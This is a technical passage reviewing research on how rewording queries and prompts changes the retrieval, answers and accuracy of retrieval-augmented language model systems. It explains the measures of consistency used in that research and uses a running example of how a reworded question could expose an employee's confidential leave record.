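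Scoring accounts for part of these gaps. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. Under conventional automatic scoring, the Gemma-2 model's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the versions. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise found, over 140,000 outputs from four models, that much of the effect of format came from whether a program could parse the output. But results on individual questions still varied when the averages were steady. When people checked a sample of the answers from *Flaw or Artifact?*, correctness was the same across all 12 versions for only 73% of questions.

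Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared older open models with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
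| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 21.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 14.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Stray characters around the prompt no longer affected the newer models much, but damaged words still did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but in a separate test step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The small losses from paraphrasing may understate its effect, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and could have made the questions clearer.

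### The question and what the model learned in training

To test the generator separately from the retriever, Perçin and colleagues gave three small models only the correct passages and changed nothing but the question. For comparison, they also tested the models "closed-book", with no passages, so that they relied on training alone. Typos greatly reduced performance in the closed-book test, but much less when the models had the passages, at least with typos in 10% of the words. This is probably because the passages contain the correct spelling of the misspelt word.

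A more formal tone helped or hurt depending on the model and the dataset. Padding made little difference on general questions but caused large losses on biomedical ones. Vaguer questions did worse with and without passages. Some of these changes also altered the question's meaning. For example, "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" allows a more tentative answer than "When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?"

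The passages can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Suppose Tom's company cuts its limit to ten weeks. The model has probably seen "twelve weeks" often in training, because US federal law grants many employees that much medical leave. After "up to", the passage raises the score of "ten", while training raises the score of "twelve". A template with the words "using only the context" should favour "ten". Ning and Li's prompt instead allowed the model to use its own knowledge as well as the evidence, which makes "twelve" more likely.

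These studies give only indirect evidence of how often a model answers from its training instead of the passages. Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes contradicted the correct passage even when that passage came first, but the other four passages may have caused this. In Perçin and colleagues' tests, the model that did best with the correct passages was not consistently the best without them, so using passages well seems to be a separate ability from recalling facts learned in training.

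Confidential data is less likely to conflict with what the model learned in training. Maria's file was almost certainly not in the training data, so the model learned nothing that would contradict "nine weeks" or "depression". Training may still have made it tend to avoid discussing a named person's health, and the operator's instruction is meant to strengthen that tendency.

### Confidentiality instructions

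The instruction "Do not reveal personal information about employees" is text in the same prompt as Tom's question and Maria's sentence. It affects the answer by changing token scores, and other text can change those scores in the opposite direction.

Suppose that without the instruction, the assistant has a 30% chance of beginning a sentence about Maria. If the instruction lowers the score of that continuation by 2, the odds fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7, and the chance drops to about 5%. If Tom adds "give me a real example" and this raises the score by 2, the chance returns to 30%. The figures are invented, and the effects of words in a real model do not simply add up, but the example shows how the same instruction can work for one question and fail for another.

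Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this kind of dependence on ordinary language tasks with four models. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between a phrasing and the particular example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found a similar pattern on medical questions, where changing the prompt's structure moved accuracy by about half a point but changed the answers to more than half of the questions. Neither paper tested confidentiality instructions, so these figures don't estimate how often such an instruction fails. But they suggest that an operator who picks the version with the fewest leaks on fifty test questions has learned little about how it will do on the next question.

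Other parts of the system prompt can matter as much as the confidentiality instruction. Tom's operator also wrote "Be brief", which encourages the assistant to stop after "twelve weeks". If the operator later replaces this with "Be friendly and give helpful detail", the answers will be longer and more likely to include Maria's nine weeks, even though the sentence about personal information is unchanged. That sentence also doesn't define personal information, so a model could follow it by leaving out Maria's name and still reveal who she is.

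## How is prompt sensitivity measured?

To measure how much a retrieval-augmented system's answers depend on phrasing, its operator can take a set of questions, write several rewordings of each, check that they still ask the same thing, and run every version more than once. The operator then compares whether the system searched, which passages it retrieved and what it answered for each version. Published studies follow parts of this procedure, but they differ in where the rewordings come from and what they count as a change, so two studies of the same system can report very different sensitivity.

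### Where the rewordings come from

The simplest way to vary a prompt is with a program that applies rules, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms from a list. The tester knows exactly what changed and can raise the rate of errors step by step. However, the results may not resemble anything a person would type. Jang and colleagues used a software library that turned a question about a film director's child into "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", which includes errors people rarely make, such as "ght" for "the".

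Language models write more fluent rewordings, in whatever style the tester asks for. To get hard-to-read versions, Jang and colleagues told the model to keep the length about the same, aim for a poor readability score and keep the embedding similarity to the original above 0.7. A similarity limit helps preserve the meaning, but enforcing it also removes the rewordings that move the query's embedding furthest, which are the most likely to change what a dense retriever returns.

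People write differently from both. The human rewrites in the same collection were much shorter than the machine-made ones and harder for a language model to predict, although their meaning stayed close to the original. They are still not quite natural queries, because the twelve writers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in language processing or related fields, and they saw the original question and its answer before they wrote. An employee who needs to know about sick leave doesn't start from a well-formed question and rephrase it. A log of past queries may be a better source for an operator who has one, because it shows how different employees asked about the same policy.

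Testers measure sensitivity to the operator's wording by rewording the template while keeping the question the same. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write twelve templates for each kind of task, ranging from a bare instruction to a mock quiz show.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning makes a system look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) shows how large this error can be. The researchers had a language model paraphrase HotpotQA questions, once with the correct answer in its instructions and once without. Their RAG system gave exactly the right answer to 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with the answer and 27.4% of those written without it. In one case, the model changed a question about someone's nationality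 into one about their ethnic background, so "American" was no longer the right answer.

A system that is sensitive to wording would do worse on bolder paraphrases even if they kept the same meaning, so the lower score doesn't prove that all the failed paraphrases had changed meaning. Someone has to read the paraphrases to check. Two researchers in Jang's group checked a random sample of 100 machine-made paraphrases and passed 96% and 98% of them. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples for each combination of test and type of change, and three experts labelled smaller samples of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

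These checks are good enough for large effects, but may not be for leaks. If 3% of the rewordings changed the question's meaning, those rewordings could not explain a change in 30% of the answers. They could explain a change in 2%, and leaks may well be that rare.

The definition of "the same meaning" also matters. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. "What is the longest medical leave anyone here can take?" would pass because the answer is still twelve weeks, but "anyone here" may move the query towards the records of Tom's colleagues. That is harmless in a test of accuracy, but in a test of exposure it would mix a change of wording with a change in what the query is about.

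Automatic checks can also go wrong. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' output. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the test, in which one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement for every model. In the new version, every pair of instructions passed a model-based check, but they disregarded the result because the checker had used the program that generated the pairs.

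*Rethinking Hallucinations* mostly avoids changing the question's meaning by shuffling the order of examples or answer options instead of rewording the question. For two datasets, it uses automatic paraphrases without checking whether they keep the original meaning.

### Comparing the answers

Suppose five phrasings of Tom's question produce the answers A, A, A, B, A. Answer A is "up to twelve weeks". Answer B is "up to twelve weeks, and Maria Keller took nine this spring". Four common measures treat this result differently:

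| Measure | What it compares | Result for A A A B A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Share of correct answers before and after rewording | 0, because A and B both state the limit |
| Ambiguity | Share of questions whose answer changes under at least one phrasing | The question counts as ambiguous |
| Self-consistency | Chance that two random phrasings get the same answer | 0.68 or 0.60, depending on how they are drawn |
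| Mean pairwise distance | Average difference in meaning between two answers | 0.12, if A and B are 0.3 apart |

The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers to the original questions minus the share for the reworded ones. Calculating it requires a known correct answer, and gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. It also doesn't measure anything in the answer except the fact being checked. Jang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, so B would score as well as A. Some studies report the worst result from several rewordings, which reduces the cancelling, but the worst of six results will look bad partly by chance.

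Romanou and colleagues get more out of the same scores by splitting their variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second term is the effect of wording, and its share of the total variance is called brittleness. Two systems can have the same accuracy, say 80%, but different brittleness. One gets every question right under four phrasings out of five, so all its variance lies within questions and its brittleness is 100%. The other gets the same four-fifths of the questions right under every phrasing, so its brittleness is 0%. Splitting the variance this way still misses a change from one wrong answer to another, or from a correct answer to one that is also correct but mentions Maria.

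Ambiguity needs no correct answer:

ambiguity = questions with at least two different answers / all questions

Ambiguity is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. Because a single deviating answer is enough, the measure is useful for rare but serious events. However, it counts a question with one deviating answer in five the same as one with evenly split answers, and it rises with the number of phrasings. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, four rewordings would make 19% of questions ambiguous and twenty would make 64%. Two ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of phrasings.

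Self-consistency takes account of how often each answer occurs. If n phrasings produce answer a in nₐ cases, then

self-consistency = sum over all answers of (nₐ / n)²

For four As and one B, this is (4/5)² + (1/5)² = 0.68. The formula assumes sampling with replacement, so some pairs match a phrasing with itself and always agree. If the tester compares only different phrasings, six of the ten pairs agree and the result is 0.60. The definition in *Rethinking Hallucinations* doesn't specify which version to use, and the choice makes a noticeable difference with so few phrasings.

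*Rethinking Hallucinations* classes a question as prompt-sensitive if its self-consistency is below 0.8. A question falls below that limit if one of five phrasings produces answer B, which reveals Maria's leave. But if only one of ten phrasings does, self-consistency is 0.82 when pairs are sampled with replacement and exactly 0.80 over distinct pairs, so the question would count as stable despite the disclosure.

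Agreement also says nothing about whether the answer is acceptable. An assistant that named Maria every time would have a self-consistency of 1. So would one that refused every question. Answers can even agree by coincidence: if an assistant says "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the question, two unrelated answers match 82% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

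kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

All these measures need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. For long answers, exact matching is too strict, because two correct explanations rarely use identical words. Jang and colleagues instead embed each answer and average the distance over all pairs:

distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity of the two answers)

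In the example, four of the ten pairs compare an A with a B. If those two answers are 0.3 apart, the average distance across all ten pairs is 0.12. This measure reflects how large a change is, but the embedding doesn't account for which words matter. "Up to twelve weeks" and "up to ten weeks" are probably close together, while adding a friendly greeting could move an answer further than adding a name and a number.

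### Comparing the steps before the answer

For retrieval, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap of two sets of passages:

overlap = passages in both lists / different passages in the two lists together

Two top-5 lists that share three passages contain seven distinct passages between them, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Replacing even one of the five passages lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.67. *Rethinking Hallucinations* also applies a stricter measure, ambiguity, to retrieval by counting the questions for which at least one phrasing retrieves a different document.

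Overlap ignores the order of the passages, although order can change the answer. It also treats two near-identical passages as different. Most importantly for confidential data, it doesn't show which passage is new. Two lists with an overlap of 0.67 may differ only in Maria's sentence, and two lists with an overlap of 0 may both consist of harmless policy paragraphs. A tester measuring exposure therefore has to check each list for the specific confidential passages.

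If a system decides for itself whether to search, the tester can count flips, which are questions where rewording changes the decision. A flip doesn't show which decision was better. To judge that, Jang and colleagues ran each model without retrieval and treated a search as necessary only if the model answered incorrectly. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude lucky guesses. If Tom's assistant answers "twelve weeks" from what it learned about US law, the rule treats searching the company's policy as unnecessary, even though the answer is right only because the two limits happen to match.

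The number of searches can change too. Suppose the original question leads to two searches, and four rewordings lead to 2, 2, 4 and 2. Jang and colleagues use a relative error for each rewording:

relative error = |searches after rewording − searches for the original| / searches for the original

(If the original led to no search, they divide by 1.) The rewording with four searches has a relative error of 1, and the average over the four rewordings is 0.25. They also divide the standard deviation of all five counts by their mean, which gives 0.8 / 2.4 = 0.33, and convert this coefficient of variation into a score:

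stability = 1 / (1 + coefficient of variation)

Here the score is 0.75, and constant counts would score 1. The score does not show whether rewording led to more searches or fewer, which matters because only additional searches create more chances of exposure. The counts also do not show whether the system searched for something different.

### Finding which component is responsible

When reworded questions get different answers, the cause may lie in the passages, in the generator or in both. The Con-RAG paper separates them with three comparisons. Write q₀ for the original query and qᵢ for a rewording. In the notation used earlier, the paper compares:

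- the retrieved sets R(qᵢ, D), for retriever consistency
- the answers G(qᵢ, R(q₀, D)), for generator consistency
- the answers G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D)), for end-to-end consistency

Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard overlap between the passages retrieved for each pair of rewordings. The other two measures are the average similarity of the answers, based either on shared word sequences or on a language model that classifies two answers as consistent or not. For generator consistency, every rewording receives the passages retrieved for the original query, so any disagreement comes from the generator. If agreement falls further when each rewording retrieves its own passages, the additional drop comes from retrieval.

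The researchers tested this on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers. They sorted the questions by how much the retrieved sets overlapped, and another language model judged the answers:

| Average overlap of retrieved sets | Share of questions | Generator consistency | End-to-end consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 31% | 67.0% | 41.5% | 25.5 points |
| 0.2–0.5 | 45% | 68.4% | 54.0% | 14.4 points |
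| 0.5–1 | 24% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 4.3 points |

Generator consistency hardly varies between the groups, so the questions with low overlap were not simply harder to answer consistently. The different passages probably caused most of the extra disagreement. But even with identical passages, about a third of the answer pairs disagreed, so fixing the retriever alone would not have made this system consistent.

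The difference in the last column also includes the effect of passage order, because fixing the passages fixes their order as well. And the three comparisons leave out a useful fourth one, in which the original question is answered with the passages that a rewording retrieved. For a single suspicious answer, the operator can run all four combinations. The result might look like this:

| | Passages from the original query | Passages from the informal query |
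|---|---|---|
| Original question to the generator | Up to twelve weeks | Mentions Maria |
| Informal question to the generator | Up to twelve weeks | Mentions Maria |

Here the leak depends on which passages the generator receives, and the question's tone makes no difference when the passages are the same. If Maria appeared only in the bottom row, the generator would be reacting to the wording of the question. If she appeared only in the bottom right cell, the leak would require both the informal question and the passages it retrieved.

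*RARE*, a 2025 benchmark by Zeng, Cao and colleagues that is unrelated to the 2026 work of the same name, uses a similar split but scores correctness instead of agreement. One score varies the query and keeps the correct document fixed. Another keeps the query fixed and alters the document, for example by deleting the sentence with the answer. For a third, the generator receives the original question with passages from several retrievers. None of the three measures what happens when a reworded query retrieves its own passages, which is how a rewording of Tom's question would expose Maria's file.

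*RARE* handles missing information better than a plain accuracy score. If the model can answer a question without any passages, it has to stay correct whatever passages it receives. If it can't, it has to answer correctly when the passages contain the answer and otherwise say that the information isn't available. A system therefore gets credit for not guessing when a rewording retrieves the wrong passages.

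### Separating wording from chance

Repeated runs of the same prompt show how much disagreement arises by chance, and Ning and Li give a formula for subtracting it. They studied the effect of adding documents to an index, but the calculation works equally well for two wordings:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the wordings − average disagreement within each wording

Suppose Tom's original question gets A twice, and the informal version gets A once and B once. Two of the four comparisons between the wordings disagree, which is 50%. Within each wording, the two answers to the original match (0% disagreement) and the two answers to the informal version differ (100%), so the average is also 50%. The excess is therefore zero, and the single B is not yet evidence that the wording matters. If the informal version gets B both times, disagreement is 100% between the wordings and 0% within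 them, so the excess is 100%. Because this is only one question, a tester would average the excess over many.

The correction for chance can be large. In Ning and Li's main experiment, answers from the smaller and larger indexes differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. About half of that was chance, since repeated runs disagreed 11% of the time. They kept the retrieved passages fixed between repeats, so their baseline includes only variation from the generator. In a system that chooses its own searches, each repeat has to rerun the searches too.

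Subtraction can understate the prompt sensitivity of a system that often disagrees with itself when a prompt is repeated, because the system has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 models to rate the coherence of summaries from one to five, using two differently worded instructions. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating 67% of the time across the two wordings and 100% of the time when the instruction was repeated, a loss of 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating 62% of the time across wordings and 67% of the time on repeats, a loss of only 5 points. The difference alone would make DeepSeek look much more stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement on repeats is below 90%. Reporting both rates also helps, because a user who gets contradictory answers is no better off if chance is the cause.

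Excess disagreement is also a poor measure of rare events. For exact matches, Ning and Li show that its expected value is half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' answer probabilities. If answers to the original question never mention Maria and answers to the informal version mention her 10% of the time, the excess is (0.1² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.01, or one percentage point. A leak in one run out of ten would therefore barely change the average. Comparing the two leak rates directly is better, but it takes many runs. With a 10% leak rate, three runs would show no leak 73% of the time.

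Setting the temperature to 0 takes less compute than repeated runs, but it is an incomplete substitute for them. Jang and colleagues measured flips in the retrieval decision on one dataset at four temperatures from 0 to 1, and the rate stayed between 43% and 45%. If random sampling had caused most of the flips, the rate should have fallen sharply at 0. They also repeated their full evaluation three times, and the standard deviation of the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was at most 2.3 points. The accuracy figures are therefore repeatable, though individual answers may still vary between runs.

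A tester should not treat rewordings of one question as independent evidence, because anything unusual about the question affects all of them. A hundred questions with six rewordings each are closer to a hundred observations than to six hundred. Ning and Li estimate their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its answers.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

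Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. In their multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options instead of using its written answer. With some templates, the model was supposed to answer in a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B". If it is about to write "I", the probabilities it assigns to the bare options may reveal little about its choice. For open questions, the conventional method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

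On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this kind of scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. Nearly all of that spread disappeared when a language model judged whether the answers were correct. The rankings of four models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. In mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so the problem seems to be rigid matching rather than the lack of a language model. People who scored a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

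This is strong evidence that many published accuracy gaps were too large, but weaker evidence that the models themselves are stable. Even with human scoring, the answers to about a quarter of the questions changed between correct and incorrect, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 48% did. Hua and colleagues interpret the same data as high agreement. Both descriptions are accurate, but the average matters more for ranking models, while the individual changes matter more to someone asking a single question.

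Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the judge may itself be sensitive to wording. Rewording its instructions reduced agreement by an average of 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, after subtracting the disagreement on repeats. The drop was smallest for choosing the more relevant of two passages and largest for rating coherence. This probably affects Hua's results only a little, because their judge was given the correct answer, which makes the task easier, and a second judge model produced nearly the same scores. It matters more for measures like Con-RAG's, where the judge has to decide whether two answers are consistent without a reference answer.

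Jang and colleagues checked their scoring by comparing two methods. For one system on multi-step questions, human rewrites lowered the share of answers containing the reference from 37.0% to 23.8%, and a score based on shared words fell from 0.396 to 0.283. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods match text, so a correct answer worded differently from the reference could score low on both.

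Strict scoring can also hide an effect. When Ning and Li required exact matches, answers from the two indexes disagreed 81% of the time and repeats disagreed 75% of the time, an excess of 6 points. When a judge compared meaning instead, raw disagreement was much lower, but the excess was 10 points. Exact matching had added so much disagreement to the baseline that it hid some of the real change.

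The objection also applies only partly to RAG systems. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, not the questions, and their tests involved no retrieval. The scoring method doesn't affect whether a rewording brings Maria's sentence into the top five. A more tolerant judge could even make leaks harder to detect. One of Hua's judging prompts tells the model to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. Such a judge would mark "up to twelve weeks, and Maria Keller took nine this spring" as fully correct.

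## How much do answers change in tests?

In published tests, turning a question into a command or making it more formal usually lowers a RAG system's accuracy only slightly. Typos and rewrites by people can reduce the number of correct answers by about half. Most of these figures come from small or older models answering public questions, usually from Wikipedia. The tests in this section did not measure leaks of confidential data, so they show how much wording affects retrieval and answers, but not how often it causes a leak.

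### Results for whole systems

Jang and colleagues tested complete systems on 500 questions from each of six public sets. Questions in three of the sets need one fact, and those in the other three combine several. Each question had the six machine-made rewordings shown earlier, and volunteers rewrote 100 questions from each set twice. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B, a larger model trained to reason step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the multi-step sets, averaged over three runs with keyword retrieval. The plain system searches for every question, while DRAGIN and Search-o1 are the two adaptive designs described earlier.

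| Wording | Llama, plain | Llama, DRAGIN | QwQ, plain | QwQ, Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.1 | 41.0 | 28.6 | 62.2 |
| Command | 36.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 63.7 |
| Statement | 34.9 | 38.8 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| Hard to read | 34.1 | 40.5 | 25.9 | 63.9 |
| Ungrammatical | 35.6 | 38.9 | 26.1 | 60.9 |
| Informal | 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.8 | 59.4 |
| Misspelt | 21.6 | 21.2 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| Rewritten by a person | 19.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 57.5 |

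Misspelling did the most harm in three of the four columns. The main single-run result for QwQ with Search-o1 was similar to the average, with accuracy falling from 63.4% to 50.6%.

Informal wording also hurt results, except with Search-o1. One informal version asks about the "kid" of the director of a "flick", and a keyword retriever cannot match these words with "child" and "film". In Search-o1, the model writes its own search queries, so it probably translates the slang before searching. It cannot correct a misspelt name as easily if it doesn't recognise the name.

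The results for human rewrites are less certain because they cover only 100 questions per set. The comparison doesn't show whether the scores for the original wording cover the same 100. With so few questions, the choice of questions alone could easily shift a score by five points, so the drop from 62.2% to 57.5% is weak evidence. The drops of 17 to 19 points for Llama are too large to explain this way. Charts limited to the matching questions also show lower accuracy for human rewrites on most sets.

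Accuracy also fell with a dense retriever, Contriever. Llama's accuracy under DRAGIN dropped from 37.6% to 17.9% for human rewrites and to 23.0% for typos. QwQ's accuracy with Search-o1 dropped from 59.2% to 43.4% for human rewrites and to 45.8% for typos. But Contriever dates from 2021, and Li and colleagues found it much more sensitive to typos than most of the newer retrievers they tested. A company using a recent embedding model would probably see smaller drops in accuracy.

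Human rewrites changed search decisions on up to 55% of questions, as described earlier, but these changes don't seem to be the main reason accuracy fell. On SQuAD, where these changes were common, human rewrites lowered QwQ's accuracy by about 9 points with Search-o1 and by about 11 points in the plain system, which always searches.

The number of searches can also change without affecting accuracy, and a tester who checked only the answers would miss this. On the multi-step set, the number of searches QwQ made with Search-o1 differed from the original by an average of 83% for commands and 79% for typos, but only typos lowered its accuracy.

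Some rewordings improve accuracy. On Natural Questions, the accuracy of Llama with DRAGIN rose from 41.8% to 47.2% when questions were rephrased as commands, perhaps because the rephrasing tidied up abrupt Google searches. QwQ with Search-o1 appeared to gain even more from hard-to-read wording, rising from 53.5% to 67.8%, but its score on the original questions had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over the three runs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

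### Where the figure of 15–20% comes from

Sun, Liu and Shao write in *CQC-RAG* (2026) that rewording a query without changing its meaning lowers retrieval performance by 15–20% on average, and by more than 40% in extreme cases. They cite *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), which varied the formality, readability, politeness and grammar of questions from four datasets. That study tested two retrievers and nine language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

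The 2025 preprint of *Out of Style* highlights the largest losses. Recall@5, the share of correct passages that appear in the top five, fell by up to 40.41% for less formal queries. The share of answers that matched the reference fell by up to 38.86% for queries with grammatical errors. Both are relative losses, so a fall from 50% to 30% would count as a 40% loss.

The "more than 40%" in Sun and colleagues' paper therefore matches the worst retrieval result. Their average is harder to interpret because they don't specify which retrievers and rewordings it covers. Their examples of rewording are synonyms and changes between active and passive voice. Cao and colleagues' test doesn't have separate categories for these, but both occur in its less readable questions, since the instructions for writing them were to use passive constructions and academic synonyms.

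Results from Perçin and colleagues provide an independent check. They tested two dense retrievers and two versions of BM25 on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and a biomedical set called BioASQ, with five rewordings of each type per question. The table averages the relative loss of Recall@5 over the three sets:

| Change to the query | Dense retrievers | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| More formal tone | 4% | 10% |
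| Padding | 9% | 30% |
| Vaguer wording | 15% | 24% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 17% | 19% |
| Typos in 25% of words | 36% | 38% |

The average over all five changes is about 16% for the dense retrievers and 24% for BM25. An average of 15–20% is therefore plausible, but the figure depends heavily on which rewordings a test includes. A test of formal paraphrases alone would give a much lower figure, and one with many typos would give roughly twice as much. Vaguer wording also changes the meaning somewhat, so that row partly measures the effect of asking a worse question.

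These data only partly support the study's conclusion that typos harm keyword retrieval less than dense retrieval. BM25 lost fewer percentage points than the dense retrievers on the two general question sets. But it started from a much lower score on Natural Questions and lost a slightly larger share of that score than the dense retrievers lost of theirs. On the biomedical questions, it lost more by both measures. An operator who expects many typos therefore has little reason to choose BM25 on this evidence.

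Recall also doesn't reflect many changes in the retrieved passages. With typos in 10% of the words, one dense retriever's Recall@5 on Natural Questions fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, so the top five passages must have changed for at least 14.6% of the questions. The true share is probably much higher, because swapping one irrelevant passage for another leaves recall the same. Maria's sentence could enter the top five this way, and the exposure would not affect recall as long as the leave policy stayed there too.

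### Which rewordings do the most harm?

The studies agree best on typos, although their category names can be misleading. In *Out of Style*, Cao and colleagues found their largest loss in answers for "grammatical errors", a category made up of typos and the awkward wording left by translating a question into another language and back. Jang and colleagues put typos in a separate category from grammar mistakes, which did little harm in most of their tests. Their ungrammatical questions have errors such as "childs" for "children", which leave names and most other words intact.

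The number of errors in a question matters as well as their type. In Perçin and colleagues' data, at least doubling the number of typos roughly doubled the retrieval loss. Their program imitated typing mistakes by replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, and it left some common words unchanged. Jang and colleagues' program could turn several words of one question into unlikely misspellings. An employee who makes one typo in a long question will probably see a smaller effect than either study's heavier typo tests suggest.

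*FLUKE* (2026) tested language models without retrieval and found a different order, with fluent changes to syntax or style doing more harm overall than corruptions such as flipped letters. One likely reason is that a language model can often infer the intended word from context, while a retriever has to find the right passage using the damaged query. The comparison isn't exact because *FLUKE* also tests negation, which changes a sentence's meaning and so isn't a rewording in the sense used here.

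The 2025 benchmark *RARE* suggests that changing words in a question can affect the answer even after retrieval has succeeded. It gave each model the correct passage and altered only the question. Word-level typos and synonyms did more harm than changes to single characters, altered grammar or added irrelevant information. The generator may fail to match a synonym in the question to the term in the passage, especially in *RARE*'s financial and policy reports, where similar terms can have different technical meanings.

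Rephrasing a question as a command or statement, or in a more formal tone, usually had little effect on accuracy. People's own rewrites lowered accuracy more, and often combined several changes, such as dropped words, slang and a typo. A test that applies only one clean type of paraphrase at a time therefore probably underestimates how much accuracy varies between employees asking the same thing.

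### Retrieval or the generator?

Perçin and colleagues also examined which component was responsible for changed answers. For each reworded question, they recorded how much retrieval got worse and how much the complete system's answer got worse, and calculated the correlation between the two. They did the same for the generator using its answers when it received only the correct passages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a dense retriever called BGE:

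| Change to the query | General questions: retrieval | General questions: generator | Biomedical questions: retrieval | Biomedical questions: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| More formal tone | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Vaguer wording | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typos in 25% of words | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

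On general questions from Natural Questions, the complete system's performance fell along with the retriever's for every type of change. On biomedical questions, this was true only for typos. Padding and vaguer wording affected the answers mainly through the generator, even when it had the right passages. Improving the retriever alone would therefore not fix all of these problems.

All the correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, which is its square. One reason is that the measures are coarse. The answer to a single question either contains the reference or doesn't, and losing one correct passage may not matter if another has the same fact. The effects of the components may also interact. A padded question might be harmless with the correct passages but cause an error when one passage is misleading. Operators can use the correlations to decide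 where to look first, but replacing one component at a time, as in the four combinations described earlier, provides stronger evidence about a particular answer.

### More accurate but less consistent

Retrieval can improve a model's answers on average while making some of them depend more on wording. *Rethinking Hallucinations* tested this with ten paraphrases of each item from two Wikipedia-based test sets. In one, the model judged whether a claim was true, and in the other it chose the correct continuation of a text. The researchers divided the items into those the model consistently got right, those it consistently got wrong, and those where its answer depended on the phrasing. They then added keyword retrieval and recorded which items changed category.

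Many items moved into the consistently correct group, so retrieval helped overall. But many items that the model had consistently got wrong now had answers that depended on the phrasing, while fewer moved in the opposite direction.

Suppose again that Tom's company has cut its leave limit to ten weeks. Without retrieval, a model that learned the US rule in training might answer "twelve" every time. With retrieval, it answers "ten" when the question's wording retrieves the new policy and "twelve" when it doesn't. Retrieval makes the system more accurate, but Tom and a colleague may now get conflicting answers if they phrase the question differently. Whether this is an improvement depends on how people use the system. Conflicting answers may prompt someone to check the policy, whereas a consistent error would not.

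The researchers attribute the new inconsistency to retrieval. Items with unstable answers were much more likely to have different documents retrieved for different paraphrases. This is only a correlation, and unusually difficult items might have both unstable retrieval and unstable answers. The Con-RAG experiment described earlier also supports the retrieval explanation. The researchers' study is limited by the unchecked paraphrases mentioned earlier, and because the models chose between fixed options instead of writing answers.

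In *RARE*, all nine generators scored lower with altered passages than with altered questions. Their scores fell even when the researchers only translated the correct passage into another language and back, which was meant to preserve the answer. The generators had particular difficulty when the passages did not contain the answer.

This could turn a retrieval failure into a leak. Suppose a rewording of Tom's question retrieves Maria's sentence but not the leave policy. The assistant should reply that it cannot find the limit. If it instead answers "nine weeks", the only number available, it gives Tom the wrong limit and repeats a detail from Maria's file. Tom may not realise where the number came from, but the assistant could well tell him if he asks for an explanation.

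### Are better models steadier?

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different consistency. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of a set of medical questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the answer options into 20 different orders, Llama 2 changed its answer at least once for 61% of the questions, while Llama 3, the newer and smaller model, did so for 31%. This test did not involve retrieval, but it shows that a larger model is not always more consistent.

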